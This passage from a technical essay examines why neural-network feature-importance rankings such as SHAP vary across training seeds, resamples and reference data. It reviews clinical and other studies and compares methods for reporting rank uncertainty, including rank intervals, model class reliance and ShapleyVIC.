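Which of these networks training produces depends on the starting weights. For example, a model without hidden layers has the output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + vz. Each training step changes each weight in proportion to the prediction error multiplied by that weight's input. Because x₁ and x₂ are identical, w₁ and w₂ always change by the same amount. Their sum moves towards 1, but their difference stays at its starting value.

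If w₁ starts at 0.3 and w₂ at −0.1, they finish at 0.7 and 0.3, and x₁ ranks first with a score of 0.56. If both start at 0, they finish at 0.5 each, and z ranks first. One of the copies ranks first whenever the starting weights differ by more than 0.2. If the starting weights are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.2, z ranks first in 52% of training runs and each copy in 24%. Two runs then have the same top feature only 39% of the time, although every run produces the same predictions.

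The same argument applies to the two weights that lead into any hidden node of a larger network. In the simple model, a penalty on large weights removes the effect, because the penalty on two weights that add up to 1 is smallest when both are 0.5.

Real features are rarely exact copies of each other, but haemoglobin and haematocrit come close. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) analyses linear regression with two standardised features whose correlation is ρ. When ρ is high, shifting weight from one feature to the other barely changes the error. The curvature of the error is proportional to 1 − ρ in that direction and to 1 + ρ when both weights change equally. At a correlation of 0.95, training therefore corrects the difference between the weights 39 times more slowly than their sum. If training stops early, much of the random starting difference remains.

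Retraining on a new sample of patients has a related effect. The variance of the estimated difference between the two weights is proportional to 1/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation between the two features, so at ρ = 0.95 it is 20 times as large as for uncorrelated features. More patients reduce this variance, but highly correlated features require many more of them for the same precision.

In their main theorem, Caraker and colleagues prove that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once when equally good models put two features in opposite orders. A faithful ranking matches the scores of the model it describes, a stable one stays the same after retraining, and a complete one orders every pair of features. For example, one of the first two networks in the table puts x₁ above x₂ and the other puts x₂ above x₁, so a single ranking for both has to contradict one of them or leave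 the pair tied.

The proof is four lines long and assumes that such opposing models exist. The preprint, by three independent researchers, reports unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. It also conjectures that very wide neural networks have the same flat direction between correlated features.

Features can change places between training runs even when they are not correlated. If two features' scores differ by Δ on average over many runs, and the difference has a standard deviation of σ, the probability that a new run reverses their usual order is about Φ(−Δ/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is 2% when Δ is twice σ, 16% when Δ equals σ and 50% when Δ is zero. Features with nearly equal scores will often swap, so the order of the seventh and eighth features in a long list may mean very little.

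### Changing the seed and nothing else

Images provide some of the cleanest experiments on training randomness. Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2021), in *Agree to Disagree*, trained networks of identical design on a set of 77,483 chest X-rays to detect oedema, a build-up of fluid. For each pair of networks, they then trained a logistic regression to guess which network a given set of SHAP values came from. If M is the share of correct guesses, the consistency of the two networks is:

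C = 1 − 2|M − 0.5|

A consistency of 1 means the guesses are no better than chance, and 0 means they are always right. When only the seed changed, the average consistency was 0.33, or about 83% correct guesses. With Integrated Gradients, it was 0.20 when the seed changed and 0.12 when the order of the training images changed. The networks' accuracy varied little, with a mean of 76% and a standard deviation of about one percentage point.

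The researchers also trained multilayer perceptrons to recognise handwritten digits. The consistency was between 0.06 and 0.07 whether they changed the seed, the order of the images or the dropout rate. It was 0.94 for support vector machines, a type of classifier whose training leads to a single best solution. The fair comparison is between these results, all on digits. The paper's abstract instead compares the 94% with the 33% for X-rays, which understates the gap.

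This measure does not test rankings directly. If one network's SHAP values were all slightly higher than another's, the logistic regression could tell the networks apart perfectly even though the features ranked in the same order. The X-ray result shows that changing the seed affects explanations systematically, but not how often it changes which features rank highest.

Seeds can change rankings outside neural networks too. In *Stabilizing Machine Learning for Reproducible and Explainable Results*, Vos, van Eijk and colleagues (2024) studied random forests, which average many decision trees grown on random parts of the data. They used new seeds to rerun a published analysis of five schizophrenia trials. Overall balanced accuracy hardly moved, from 0.737 to 0.735, but feature importance changed. On a breast cancer dataset with 683 patients, they tried two seeds with a single split into training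 and test data. Cell size ranked first both times, but the next four places changed. With two forms of cross-validation, bare nuclei ranked first instead.

Few studies seem to change only the seed of a neural network and then compare its feature rankings on ordinary patient records. The most detailed evidence on thousands of biological measurements comes from cells in a laboratory.

### Rankings of molecules in infected lung cells

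Researchers often use SHAP to look for biomarkers in multi-omics data, which combine measurements of many kinds of molecule from the same sample. *Consistency of feature attribution in deep learning architectures for multi-omics* (Claborne, Flores and colleagues, 2026) tested how reproducible the resulting biomarker lists are, using two datasets from influenza experiments on a human lung cancer cell line.

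One dataset has 60 samples, half of them infected with the 2009 pandemic virus and half uninfected. After cleaning, it covers 2,146 proteins, 241 lipids and 120 metabolites (small molecules such as sugars and amino acids). The other dataset has 115 samples after cleaning, in four classes: uninfected cells and cells infected with one of three variants of H7N9 bird flu. The data for each type of molecule goes into its own small network with two hidden layers. The model averages the outputs of these networks or joins them end to end, and a final layer classifies the sample.

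Claborne and colleagues ranked the molecules by mean absolute SHAP, calculated with DeepExplainer, and trained the network ten times for each setting. They trained on all the samples at once instead of in batches, so runs with the same design differed only in their starting weights and dropout. Even the molecules with the best average ranks sometimes fell from the top 1% to the middle of the list, and some top-ranked molecules in one run were below the median in another. Other molecules were usually near the bottom but occasionally ranked high, and someone who trained the network only once could easily have mistaken one of these for a biomarker.

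The team also added up to 4,000 columns of random numbers to the metabolite data. (The journal article gives the maximum as 40,000 in one place, but its list of layer sizes and the preprint by Claborne, Flores and colleagues (2025) both give 4,000.) With 4,000 columns added, 97% of the metabolite network's inputs were noise. The weighted Kendall correlation with the original ranking fell steadily as the noise increased. The reference was a set of networks that differed only in their seed, so the effect of the noise was in addition to ordinary variation between runs. Real metabolites that had ranked highly tended to fall below the proteins, even though the protein data were unchanged.

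Changing the layer sizes did not reliably solve the problem. In one version, the metabolite network grew with the noise while the protein network shrank from 128 nodes per layer to as few as 21. The rankings became more stable, but the classification got worse. When the protein network started with 512 nodes per layer, keeping the sizes fixed gave the more stable rankings instead. A researcher cannot tell from these results which layer sizes would give a fair comparison between proteins and metabolites.

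Despite these changes in rank, the selected molecules still predicted well. Claborne and colleagues took the top 75%, 50%, 25% or 10% from each ranking, across several layer sizes and both ways of combining the data, and trained a random forest on them. The mean AUROCs were:

| Dataset and way of combining | All molecules | Top 75% | Top 50% | Top 25% | Top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two classes, averaged | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
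| Two classes, joined | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Four classes, averaged | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Four classes, joined | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.70 |

Many different sets of molecules evidently contain enough information to recognise an infection, which fits the example of the duplicated laboratory value. But it is hard to tell from these results whether SHAP chose the best molecules, because the table has no comparison with randomly chosen sets of the same size. Even the top 10% of the smaller dataset is about 250 molecules, and if infection disturbs much of the cell's chemistry, a random 250 might do just as well. The test sets were also small, which may be why the top 75% did worse than the top 10% in the first row.

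The team looked up which biological processes the top molecules belong to and found that the ten highest-ranked processes also tended to differ between runs. If the runs had merely swapped one molecule for another in the same process, a biologist would have reached the same conclusion from each list. Instead, the conclusion would depend on the seed. This does not prove that any of the lists is wrong, because an infection may alter many processes, any of which could reveal it.

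Claborne and colleagues recommend computing scores from several training runs and checking how much they vary. Their results come from one family of networks, trained on cultured-cell data with far more features than samples. A network trained on 20 routine measurements from 50,000 patients might well give much more stable rankings.

### Neural networks and tree ensembles

The clearest comparison of model types comes from a freight study. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (Balfaqih and Arief, 2026) predicted whether a shipment would travel by air or by land and sea. Its data covered 5,964 shipments of HIV medicines, test kits and other health supplies, with 47 features, 38 of which indicated the destination country. The study trained each model with 100 seeds, ranked the features by mean absolute SHAP for the first 20, and compared all 190 pairs of rankings.

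The average overlap between two runs' top five features was 0.80 for gradient boosting and 0.76 for a random forest, both of which combine many decision trees, but only 0.38 for a neural network. An overlap of 0.80 means that two runs typically share four or five of their top five features, and 0.38 means that they share two or three. Two random sets of five out of 47 features would have an overlap of about 0.06.

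The choice of measure again affects which model looks most stable. Logistic regression had the highest Spearman correlation over all 47 features, at 0.92. The tree ensembles' top features were stable, but their correlations were only 0.76 to 0.79 because the many features with almost no importance kept changing places.

Each of the 20 seeds also produced a new split into training and test data, and the SHAP calculation used only 100 test shipments and 25 reference points per run. The overlaps therefore reflect training randomness, the sample and the explanation method together. All the models shared the same splits, so comparing them is still informative. But the 0.38 figure appears to come from the smallest of the three neural networks and should not be taken as typical of neural networks in general, because that network had only two hidden nodes and sometimes converged to a poor solution.

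In *Interpretable Machine Learning for Football Performance Analysis* (2026), feature rankings also agreed less between seeds for a multilayer perceptron (mean Spearman correlation 0.91) than for a random forest (0.99). These correlations cover whole rankings, so they don't show how often the top features changed.

Architecture mattered among the neural networks too. The two smaller freight networks relied heavily on the destination country, whereas the deeper one relied more on the quantity, weight and price of the goods, as the trees did. When Balfaqih and Arief averaged each model's importance scores over the seeds, the correlations between models over all features ranged from 0.83 to 0.98. But the average overlap of the top five features was only 0.44, and one pair of models had just one top-five feature in common. The models' mean accuracies ranged from 83.3% to 86.8%.

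The rankings identified features that mattered to each model. Replacing the five top-ranked features with their average values changed the predicted probability by a mean of 18.3 percentage points, compared with 4.7 points for five random features. The rankings therefore disagree because the models themselves differ, not because the explanations are faulty.

### A fixed network with different reference patients

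In an earlier study, *An Empirical Study of the Effect of Background Data Size*, Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022) examined only the sampling error in SHAP. They trained a single network to predict death in hospital from 21 variables, using 44,918 admissions in MIMIC-III. Without changing the network, they drew new background data 100 times for each of several sample sizes. The sample size suggested in the SHAP documentation was 100 patients.

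With 100 reference patients, the order of the variables changed noticeably from one draw to the next. With 1,000, the order was more stable, and the variance of the SHAP values for age, summed over patients, fell from 153 to 11. Computing time grows in proportion to the number of reference patients, so this improvement took about ten times as long.

Yuan and colleagues divided each ranking into quarters and scored how often neighbouring variables in one ranking were also neighbours in another. With 100 reference patients, the scores from the top quarter to the bottom were 0.48, 0.27, 0.36 and 0.62. With 1,000 they were 0.66, 0.48, 0.62 and 0.82. The most and least important variables were ranked more reliably than those in the middle. One likely reason is that importance scores in the middle lie closer together, so a small error can reverse their order. Variables at either end of the list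 can also move in only one direction.

The experiment used one network and one dataset. The published table for a second measure, the Jaccard overlap, repeats the figures from the first, so it cannot confirm the result. Still, the experiment shows that part of a ranking's instability may come from something other than the network.

The choice of reference patients can also change the ranking systematically. *Balanced background and explanation data are needed in explaining deep learning models*, by Liu, Ning and colleagues, explained another MIMIC-III mortality network twice, once with reference patients of whom 8.8% had died, as in the full data, and once with reference patients of whom half had died. Some variables changed rank, while the most and least important stayed fairly constant. Drawing more reference patients would not remove this difference, because SHAP compares patients with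 a different group in each case.

### When the seed changes a patient's risk

Retrained networks can rank features differently and still make the same predictions, as the three networks with the duplicated laboratory value do for every patient. Retraining can also change predictions without changing the ranking. For example, if it multiplies every term in the logit by 1.5, a patient whose logit was −2 now has a logit of −3, and her predicted risk falls from 12% to 5%.

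Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, measured how much predictions vary when a model is retrained. They used data from GUSTO-I, a large trial of heart attack treatments, to predict death within 30 days, which occurred in 7% of patients. They trained logistic regression and a neural network with two hidden layers on 500 or 5,000 patients, repeated this 100 times, and recorded the predicted risks of 10,000 other patients. They drew a new training sample for each repetition in one arm of the experiment and changed only the random seed in the other.

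The models performed about equally well on average, but the neural network's predictions for individual patients varied much more than those of logistic regression, even when only the random seed changed. The variation was greatest for high-risk patients. Many of these changes did not affect the classification, because the decision threshold was about 7%. For example, a patient whose predicted risk moves between 20% and 35% always stays above the threshold, although her doctor might discuss the two figures with her differently.

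For simulated patients, Miller and Blume report the width of the range that contains the middle 95% of a patient's 100 predictions. For patients with a true risk between 40% and 50%, the average widths in percentage points were:

| Model | 500 patients, new sample | 500 patients, new seed only | 5,000 patients, new sample | 5,000 patients, new seed only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, deterministic training | 26.0 | 0 | 8.1 | 0 |
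| Logistic regression, random batches | 24.0 | 8.3 | 11.4 | 10.5 |
| Neural network, one hidden layer | 38.9 | 10.7 | 12.8 | 6.9 |
| Neural network, two hidden layers | 49.1 | 13.7 | 15.4 | 9.3 |

Miller and Blume describe the seed's effect on neural networks as comparable to that of a new training sample. This is fair with 5,000 patients, where changing the seed alone produces 60% of the width for the two-layer network. With 500 patients it produces only 28%, so the sample matters far more.

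The logistic regression in the second row has only six parameters, but with 5,000 patients it varied more between seeds than either neural network. The flexibility of neural networks may therefore not be the only source of instability. The regression's training algorithm uses small random batches and can stop before the weights have settled. Some of the variation between runs of a neural network may have the same cause, and longer or more careful training might reduce it.

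Patients near the simulated threshold of about 53% changed class most often. With 500 patients and only the seed changing, two runs of the two-layer network classified 8.3% of patients with a true risk between 50% and 60% differently, compared with only 0.4% of those with a true risk between 20% and 30%. Miller and Blume also cite an earlier clinical study by Lopez-Martinez and colleagues, in which repeatedly training a deep network on identical data produced significantly different rankings of high-risk patients. If a hospital can offer extra care to only 50 people, the seed may affect who receives it.

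Even networks that agree on all current patients may make different predictions when the data change. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained networks for several tasks, including medical imaging and prediction from health records. Networks that differed only in arbitrary choices such as the random seed performed equally well on ordinary test data but differently on stress tests, which measure how particular changes in the inputs affect a model's performance.

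The duplicated laboratory value shows how this can happen. Suppose that x₁ and x₂ come from two analysers that have always agreed, and that the networks' outputs are logits. The first analyser then develops a fault and reads two standard deviations too high. A patient whose predicted risk was 5% now gets 28% from the network that uses x₁, 13% from the one that averages the two readings, and still 5% from the one that uses x₂.

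## How to report a ranking's uncertainty, and what a stable ranking shows

A ranked list of features doesn't show whether retraining the network would change the order, so investigators who publish one also need to report how far each rank could move. The simplest way is to train the network many times and report the distribution of each feature's ranks. Suppose lactate ranks first in 60 of 100 runs, second in 30 and fifth in 10. Its average rank is 1.7, but a reader given only that average can't tell that lactate sometimes ranks fifth.

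Such a distribution covers only what the investigator varied, whether seeds, patients or both.

Ranges for single features also mislead when read together. A 95% range may miss the true rank 5% of the time, so with 30 features and independent errors, all 30 ranges would be right only 21% of the time. A reader who picks the top five features from the list relies on all 30 ranges at once.

### Rank intervals from pairwise tests

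*Confident Feature Ranking* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2024) proposes a rank interval for each feature, with a chosen probability, such as 95%, that every interval contains its feature's true rank. The method takes an importance value for each feature in each patient, such as the absolute SHAP value, and ranks the features by their average values across patients. A feature's true rank is the one it would have if the investigator could explain the same fitted model on an unlimited number of patients.

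For every pair of features, the investigator subtracts one feature's values from the other's, patient by patient, and divides the average difference by its standard error:

t = d̄ / (s_d / √n)

Here d̄ is the average difference over the n patients, and s_d is the standard deviation of those differences. Pairing the values matters because the same patient often has large SHAP values for several features.

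Suppose a network has four features and an investigator computes their SHAP values for 400 patients. The mean absolute SHAP values are 0.50 for lactate, 0.46 for age, 0.44 for creatinine and 0.20 for sodium. Across patients, the difference in absolute SHAP value between any two features has a standard deviation of 0.40, so each mean difference has a standard error of 0.02. Lactate therefore exceeds age with a t of 2.0 (p = 0.023) and creatinine with a t of 3.0 (p = 0.0014).

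Testing each of the six pairs in both directions gives 12 tests, and a limit of 0.05 for each would allow too many false findings. Holm's correction sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/12, the next with 0.05/11 and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its limit. Sodium's three comparisons pass easily. Lactate against creatinine also passes, because its p-value of 0.0014 is below 0.05/9. Lactate against age fails, because its p-value of 0.023 is above 0.05/8.

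A feature's best possible rank is 1 plus the number of features that significantly exceed it. Its worst possible rank is the total number of features minus the number that it significantly exceeds. (Neuhof and Benjamini number the ranks in the opposite direction, with the highest number for the most important feature.)

| Feature | Score | Features significantly above it | Features significantly below it | Rank interval |
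|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lactate | 0.50 | none | creatinine, sodium | 1 to 2 |
| Age | 0.46 | none | sodium | 1 to 3 |
| Creatinine | 0.44 | lactate | sodium | 2 to 3 |
| Sodium | 0.20 | lactate, age, creatinine | none | 4 |

Lactate, age and creatinine could each be among the two most important features, so a list of candidates for the top two has to include all three. A list made this way has at least a 95% probability of including all the true top features.

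In simulations, Neuhof and Benjamini aimed for intervals that would all be correct 90% of the time. Ranges read directly from bootstrap ranks did not always reach that rate. The pairwise method's intervals were all correct almost 100% of the time, so they are wider than they need to be. They can also fail when a few patients have extremely large importance values, which is a concern for rare clinical findings such as R in the two-feature model. In a sample of 200 patients, only about two would have R, and half of R's score would depend on them.

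The intervals also leave out training randomness, because the fitted model stays the same throughout. With enough patients, the method would give x₁ a rank interval containing only 1 for the network that received one laboratory value twice and uses x₁, and would give x₂ the same interval for the network that uses x₂. Both intervals would be correct, but neither would show that another training run could change which input ranks first.

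Neuhof and Benjamini show how to include some of this randomness. They trained random forests on repeated samples of 3,000 criminal justice records and treated each forest's permutation scores as one row of data, in place of one patient's values. With 10 forests, the ranks remained uncertain.

However, such an interval describes the average over many trained models, and a hospital uses only one. Suppose the mean gap between two features' scores is half the gap's standard deviation across training runs. With 40 runs, the t-statistic is 3.2, so the order of the averages is clear, but a single new run would still reverse that order 31% of the time. A paper about one deployed network should therefore report the spread across runs as well as the interval for the average.

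### Averaging the networks before ranking

In *Parameter Averaging for Feature Ranking*, Uçar and Hajiramezanali (2022) try to remove the variation between runs instead of reporting it. Their method, XTab, uses a small network, called a mask, to give every feature a weight for each patient. XTab multiplies each feature by its squared weight before passing the data to the layers that classify the patient. A feature's global importance is its average mask weight.

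The method repeats the whole training several times with different seeds, then averages the masks parameter by parameter. It was tested on artificial data with ten features, where feature 6 determined the outcome in 45% of cases, feature 1 in 35% and feature 2 in 20%. Single masks sometimes put these three features in the wrong order, but the average of ten masks ranked them correctly in all ten repetitions.

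It is surprising that averaging the weights works, because a network's hidden nodes have no fixed order. If node 1 responds to lactate and node 2 to age in one network, and the reverse in another, averaging produces two nodes that each respond to a mixture of both. Uçar and Hajiramezanali acknowledge that averaging networks with different starting weights can produce a poor model. In their data, the averaged mask put the features in a better order but also gave more weight to irrelevant ones. The method worked less well with five hidden layers, especially without limits on the size of the weights. They also warn that correlations between features make them hard to rank with XTab.

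Uçar and Hajiramezanali freeze the averaged mask and train a new one alongside it to recover lost accuracy. The classifier uses the sum of the two masks, but the ranking comes only from the frozen one, so it can miss a feature that the new mask emphasises. Averaging the importance scores of separately trained networks avoids this problem and does not require the networks' hidden nodes to match. However, an investigator who wants to explain predictions for later patients must keep every network, which takes more storage.

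### Importance across equally good models

Repeated training finds only those equally good models that the training procedure tends to produce. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2019), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, proposed reporting how far a feature's importance can vary across all equally good models. They define a model's reliance on a feature as its loss after shuffling the feature, divided by its original loss, so a reliance of 1 means that shuffling does not change the loss. Model class reliance is the lowest and highest reliance among all models of a given type whose loss is within a chosen margin of a reference model's.

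The duplicated laboratory value shows what such a range adds. Suppose the outcome is x₁ + 0.6z plus random noise with a variance of 0.5, and the range covers every model that splits a total weight of 1 between the two copies, with no negative weights. If x₁ gets weight w, shuffling it raises the squared error from 0.5 to 0.5 + 2w², so the reliance, which is the ratio of the second error to the first, is 1 + 4w².

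| Feature | Lowest reliance | Highest reliance |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 | 5 |
| x₂ | 1 | 5 |
| z | 2.44 | 2.44 |
| x₁ and x₂ shuffled together | 5 | 5 |

All of these models require z and the laboratory value, but none requires a particular copy of that value, a fact that a single model's ranking could not have shown.

Fisher and colleagues showed how to compute the limits for linear models and for kernel models, which predict from a patient's similarity to earlier patients. Later researchers extended the idea to random forests. Nobody can search all the possible weights of a neural network, so a range found by sampling networks may be too narrow.

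In *Shapley variable importance cloud for machine learning models*, Ning, Liu and Liu (2022) nonetheless extend their method, ShapleyVIC, from regression models to a multilayer perceptron. An earlier, related method, the variable importance cloud, had been applied to image networks only through a logistic regression that stood in for the network.

They used 17 variables from 46,318 emergency patients admitted to Singapore General Hospital to predict death within 30 days. To find nearly optimal networks, they trained perceptrons with different penalties on large weights. They then trained these further on subsets of the patients, each defined by one variable, and kept the networks whose loss was at most 5% above the minimum. For each network, they computed every variable's mean absolute SHAP value and its standard error on the same 2,486 patients.

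They combine the networks by random-effects meta-analysis, a technique that medical researchers use to pool clinical trials. It treats the score I_m from network m as a sum of three parts:

I_m = μ + u_m + e_m

μ is the average importance over networks, u_m is the amount by which this network truly differs, and e_m is the error from explaining a limited number of patients. If the true differences have a standard deviation of τ, and network m has a standard error of s_m, the network gets a weight of 1/(τ² + s_m²) in the average.

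The 95% prediction interval shows where the importance in another nearly optimal network would probably fall. Suppose μ is 0.20, τ is 0.05 and every s_m is 0.01. With 350 networks, a confidence interval for the average runs from about 0.195 to 0.205, while the prediction interval runs from 0.10 to 0.30. More networks would narrow the confidence interval but hardly change the prediction interval. The prediction interval is the relevant one for a hospital with a single network.

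Age, blood pressure and creatinine had the highest pooled importance, while sex and race were close to zero. The order differed slightly from the SHAP ranking of the best single network. Ning and colleagues suggest that the pooled order may be better, because performance changed more smoothly when they added variables in that order. This is weak evidence, because it comes from one dataset and the performance curves have no measure of uncertainty.

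The interval also depends on the use of meta-analysis and on the 5% limit. Meta-analysis assumes that separate trials have separate patients, but here every network explains the same 2,486 people, so the errors e_m tend to go in the same direction and the formula understates the average's uncertainty. In the two-feature model, with outcomes drawn at random from its predicted risks, a model that ignored the laboratory value A would have a cross-entropy only about 3% higher. This is within the 5% limit, so that model would count as nearly optimal, and A's importance could be as low as zero.

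Donnelly, Katta and colleagues (2023), in *The Rashomon Importance Distribution*, also account for variation in the data. They draw bootstrap samples of the patients, find the good models for each sample and record the share of those models in which a feature's importance is at most k. Averaging this share across samples for every k gives the distribution of the feature's importance. Each sample has the same weight, so one with a huge number of good models can't dominate. They demonstrated the method on sparse decision trees, for which software can list all the good models, but no such list is possible for a neural network.

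| Method | What it reports | Demonstrated on |
|---|---|---|
| Rank intervals | Possible ranks for one fitted model, or for an average over models | Random forests and gradient boosting |
| Parameter averaging | One ranking from several networks | Mainly shallow neural networks, without clinical data |
| Model class reliance | Lowest and highest reliance among good models | Linear and kernel models, later random forests |
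| ShapleyVIC | Pooled importance with a 95% prediction interval | Regression models, then a perceptron on hospital data |
| Rashomon importance distribution | Spread over good models and resampled data | Sparse decision trees |

Rank intervals would be the easiest to add to a paper about a clinical network, since they require only a table of SHAP values.

### Stability checks in clinical papers

Four studies from 2025 and 2026 that used at least some patient data checked the stability of their rankings in some way, but none did so for a neural network.

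Coppola, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning prediction of oxygen therapy in pediatric Mycoplasma pneumoniae pneumonia*, studied 206 children in three Italian hospitals, 42 of whom needed oxygen. Their best model was a support vector machine, with an AUROC of 0.97. They drew 100 bootstrap samples from 165 training patients and ranked the features by mean absolute SHAP in each. Five features each ranked in the top five in at least 98 samples: C-reactive protein (a sign of inflammation), lactate dehydrogenase (a sign of tissue damage), the ratio of neutrophils to lymphocytes, the neutrophil percentage and respiratory distress.

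Coppola and colleagues don't state whether they refitted the model to each sample or only recalculated SHAP values for one fitted model. If the model stayed fixed, the 98% reflects only the choice of patients to explain, not any change in what a new model would learn. The scores varied by 12 to 18% between samples. With a fixed model and absolute SHAP values that follow a half-normal distribution, they would be expected to vary by about 6%, so either the team refitted the model or a few children had unusually large values. The team also trained two neural networks, with AUROCs of 0.90 and 0.64, but did not check whether those networks' rankings were stable.

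Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Machine Learning Models for Predicting Functional and Pain Recovery*, used a random forest and XGBoost, a gradient boosting program, to predict three kinds of improvement from 21 features in 88 patients after hip fracture surgery. They divided the patients into five parts, trained the models on four and explained their predictions for the fifth, leaving out each part in turn. They repeated this with ten different divisions, which gave 50 folds. The training patients and the explained patients changed from fold to fold, but the model settings did not.

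For daily activities, haemoglobin and age ranked in the top five in at least 86% of folds with both models. Platelet count did so in 90% of folds with XGBoost but only 32% with the random forest. A feature ranked at random would reach the top five in 24% of folds. A researcher who checked only XGBoost would have called platelet count a stable predictor.

Xie and Tummala (2025), in *Machine Learning for Sensor Analytics*, compared six tree-based models on three forecasting tasks. They ranked features by SHAP in each cross-validation fold and correlated the rankings between folds. The Spearman correlations were about 0.5 to 0.6 for blood glucose, 0.73 to 0.78 for air pollution in Beijing and 0.65 to 0.82 for the energy use of buildings. The folds differed in their data but used the same features and types of model.

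In *A Machine Learning Approach for Predicting 30-Day Hospital Readmission*, Salim and Ibrahim (2026) used data on 101,766 hospital stays of people with diabetes. They retrained an XGBoost model on each of 100 bootstrap samples and counted how often each feature was in the top ten. Unlike the pneumonia paper, theirs states that the model was retrained each time. The data source and the choice of features stayed fixed.

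### From stable to reliable

Salim and Ibrahim write that their stability analysis ensures that the "reported clinical drivers of readmission risk are reproducible". One can reasonably infer reproducibility from such a check, but they also call the top features clinical drivers. That wording relies on the further argument that a stable ranking is reliable and that its top features therefore drive the outcome.

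A stable ranking doesn't show that the model predicts well. Xie and Tummala found their least stable rankings for glucose, which they describe as the most predictable of their three tasks. The rankings for air pollution were much more stable, but when they tested those models on periods later than the training data, R² (the share of variation that the predictions explain) was between −0.09 and −0.35. A negative R² means that the forecasts were worse than predicting the average every time.

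Xie and Tummala explain that the models keep finding the same weak but persistent features, such as recent pollution levels and wind speed. This is plausible, and the low correlations for glucose may be similarly harmless, because recent readings can easily swap ranks if they are almost interchangeable. But Xie and Tummala also conclude that environmental agencies can rely on the models to attribute pollution to known drivers. A model that forecasts worse than the average is poor evidence about what drives pollution in the period it failed to forecast, however consistent its ranking.

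Rankings can also look stable when no feature predicts the outcome. In the fracture study, any two training sets share 75 to 80% of their patients. Suppose all 21 features were useless and independent, and a model ranked them by the strength of their chance correlations with recovery. The feature with the strongest correlation among the 88 patients would keep most of that correlation in each training set. It would reach the top five in roughly nine folds out of ten, and the second strongest would do so in about eight.

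The study's figures are not far above this. For hip function, the most stable features reached the top five in up to 88% of folds with the random forest. For pain relief, Chen and colleagues describe the recurring features as robust correlates, although the models' AUROCs were only 0.52 to 0.57. A simple control would have been to shuffle the recovery outcomes among the patients and repeat the whole audit, to show how stable the rankings looked without any real association. The team does call its results exploratory and warns against reading them as causal.

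Large samples remove this problem, but they don't remove patterns that come from how hospitals keep records. With 101,766 hospital stays, sampling error is about 25 times smaller than with 165 patients, so a bootstrap will reproduce almost any pattern in the data, including those.

In the readmission data, for example, one feature records how the stay ended, and its categories include "expired", meaning that the patient died. Salim and Ibrahim list 101,766 stays both before and after cleaning, so they seem to have kept these patients. A model can learn from any bootstrap sample that patients who died are never readmitted. This association is strong and reproducible, but it doesn't help a doctor prevent readmissions.

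In the pneumonia study, the high rank of respiratory distress may reflect treatment guidelines as much as the course of the disease. The guidelines that the hospitals generally followed recommend oxygen for children with low oxygen saturation or marked signs of respiratory distress, so distress is partly a reason for the treatment that the model predicts. It would therefore rank high in nearly every sample from hospitals that follow the same guidelines.

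### Shortcuts in COVID-19 radiographs

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the outcome in the training data for reasons unrelated to the disease. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) documented a well-known medical case in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. Early in the pandemic, researchers built training sets using X-rays from different sources for COVID-19 patients and for other people, so a network could do well by recognising where an image came from.

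DeGrave and colleagues trained networks on such data and found that the parts of the images affecting the output included the lungs, but also the letters radiographers add to mark left and right, and the edges, where differences in positioning show. The networks performed very well on new images from the same sources and much worse on images from other hospitals.

Retraining with new seeds or on bootstrap samples of the same images could not have exposed the fault, because every sample would have contained the same difference between sources. A shortcut may make a ranking more stable, because once one feature separates the classes almost perfectly, training does little to make the network use others.

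Testing at another hospital is a better check, but DeGrave and colleagues warn that a network relying on a shortcut will still perform well if the other hospital's images contain the same shortcut. Investigators therefore need to know how the data were produced, and in particular whether staff could have recorded a feature because of the diagnosis.

### Plausible rankings and faithful rankings

Many papers check their rankings against medical knowledge. Coppola and colleagues assessed whether their top features were clinically plausible, and said this step ensured that doctors could trust the predictions. But a ranking can match doctors' expectations without accurately showing which features the model relies on.

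Judging a ranking by its plausibility can favor the wrong explanation. Suppose a network detects sepsis mainly from the time a nurse ordered a blood test. One explanation method correctly ranks the order time first, while another wrongly ranks lactate first. Doctors would prefer the second ranking, so a study that used agreement with doctors as its benchmark would choose the method that hid the network's reliance on order time.

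One result in the fracture study would fail a plausibility test. Of the 16 patients with heart disease, 10 reached the target for hip function, compared with 13 of the other 72. The models therefore associated heart disease with a better outcome, and it was among the most stable features for predicting hip function. Chen and colleagues suggest that these patients may have received closer monitoring or helpful medication, and that chance may also have contributed because the group was so small. Whatever the reason, a faithful explanation must include heart disease because the models used it.

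A ranking can also easily look plausible. Coppola and colleagues chose their candidate features partly for clinical importance before they trained any model, so almost any ordering of those features would look sensible to a paediatrician.

An implausible ranking is still useful as a warning. If the time a blood test was ordered ranks first, a doctor may notice a problem that a statistician would miss. Her surprise is a reason to investigate the data and the model, but it does not show that the explanation method is wrong.

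### Testing a ranking against a known answer

Testing faithfulness requires a case in which the investigator knows the correct answer, which she can create by planting features with known effects. Uçar and Hajiramezanali did this with their artificial data, where the correct order was feature 6, feature 1, feature 2. They also ran other methods ten times each.

| Method | Runs with the correct top three, in order |
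|---|---|
| XTab (averaged masks) | 10 of 10 |
| Saliency maps (gradients) | 5 of 10 |
| TabNet | 4 of 10 |
| INVASE | 3 of 10 |
| L2X | 0 of 10 |

TabNet, INVASE and L2X are networks that learn which features to select while they learn to predict. L2X ranked feature 1 first in all ten runs. This result was stable, but it was wrong according to the planted order. Test accuracy was above 99% in every run, and only the planted order would have revealed the error. However, L2X's developers designed it to select features, not to rank them.

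If such a test gives the wrong order, either the explanation misdescribes the network or the network has learned to predict the outcome in a different way from the one the investigator planted. To tell which, she can apply the explanation method to a model whose formula she wrote herself, such as the two-feature model, where a wrong ranking must come from the method.

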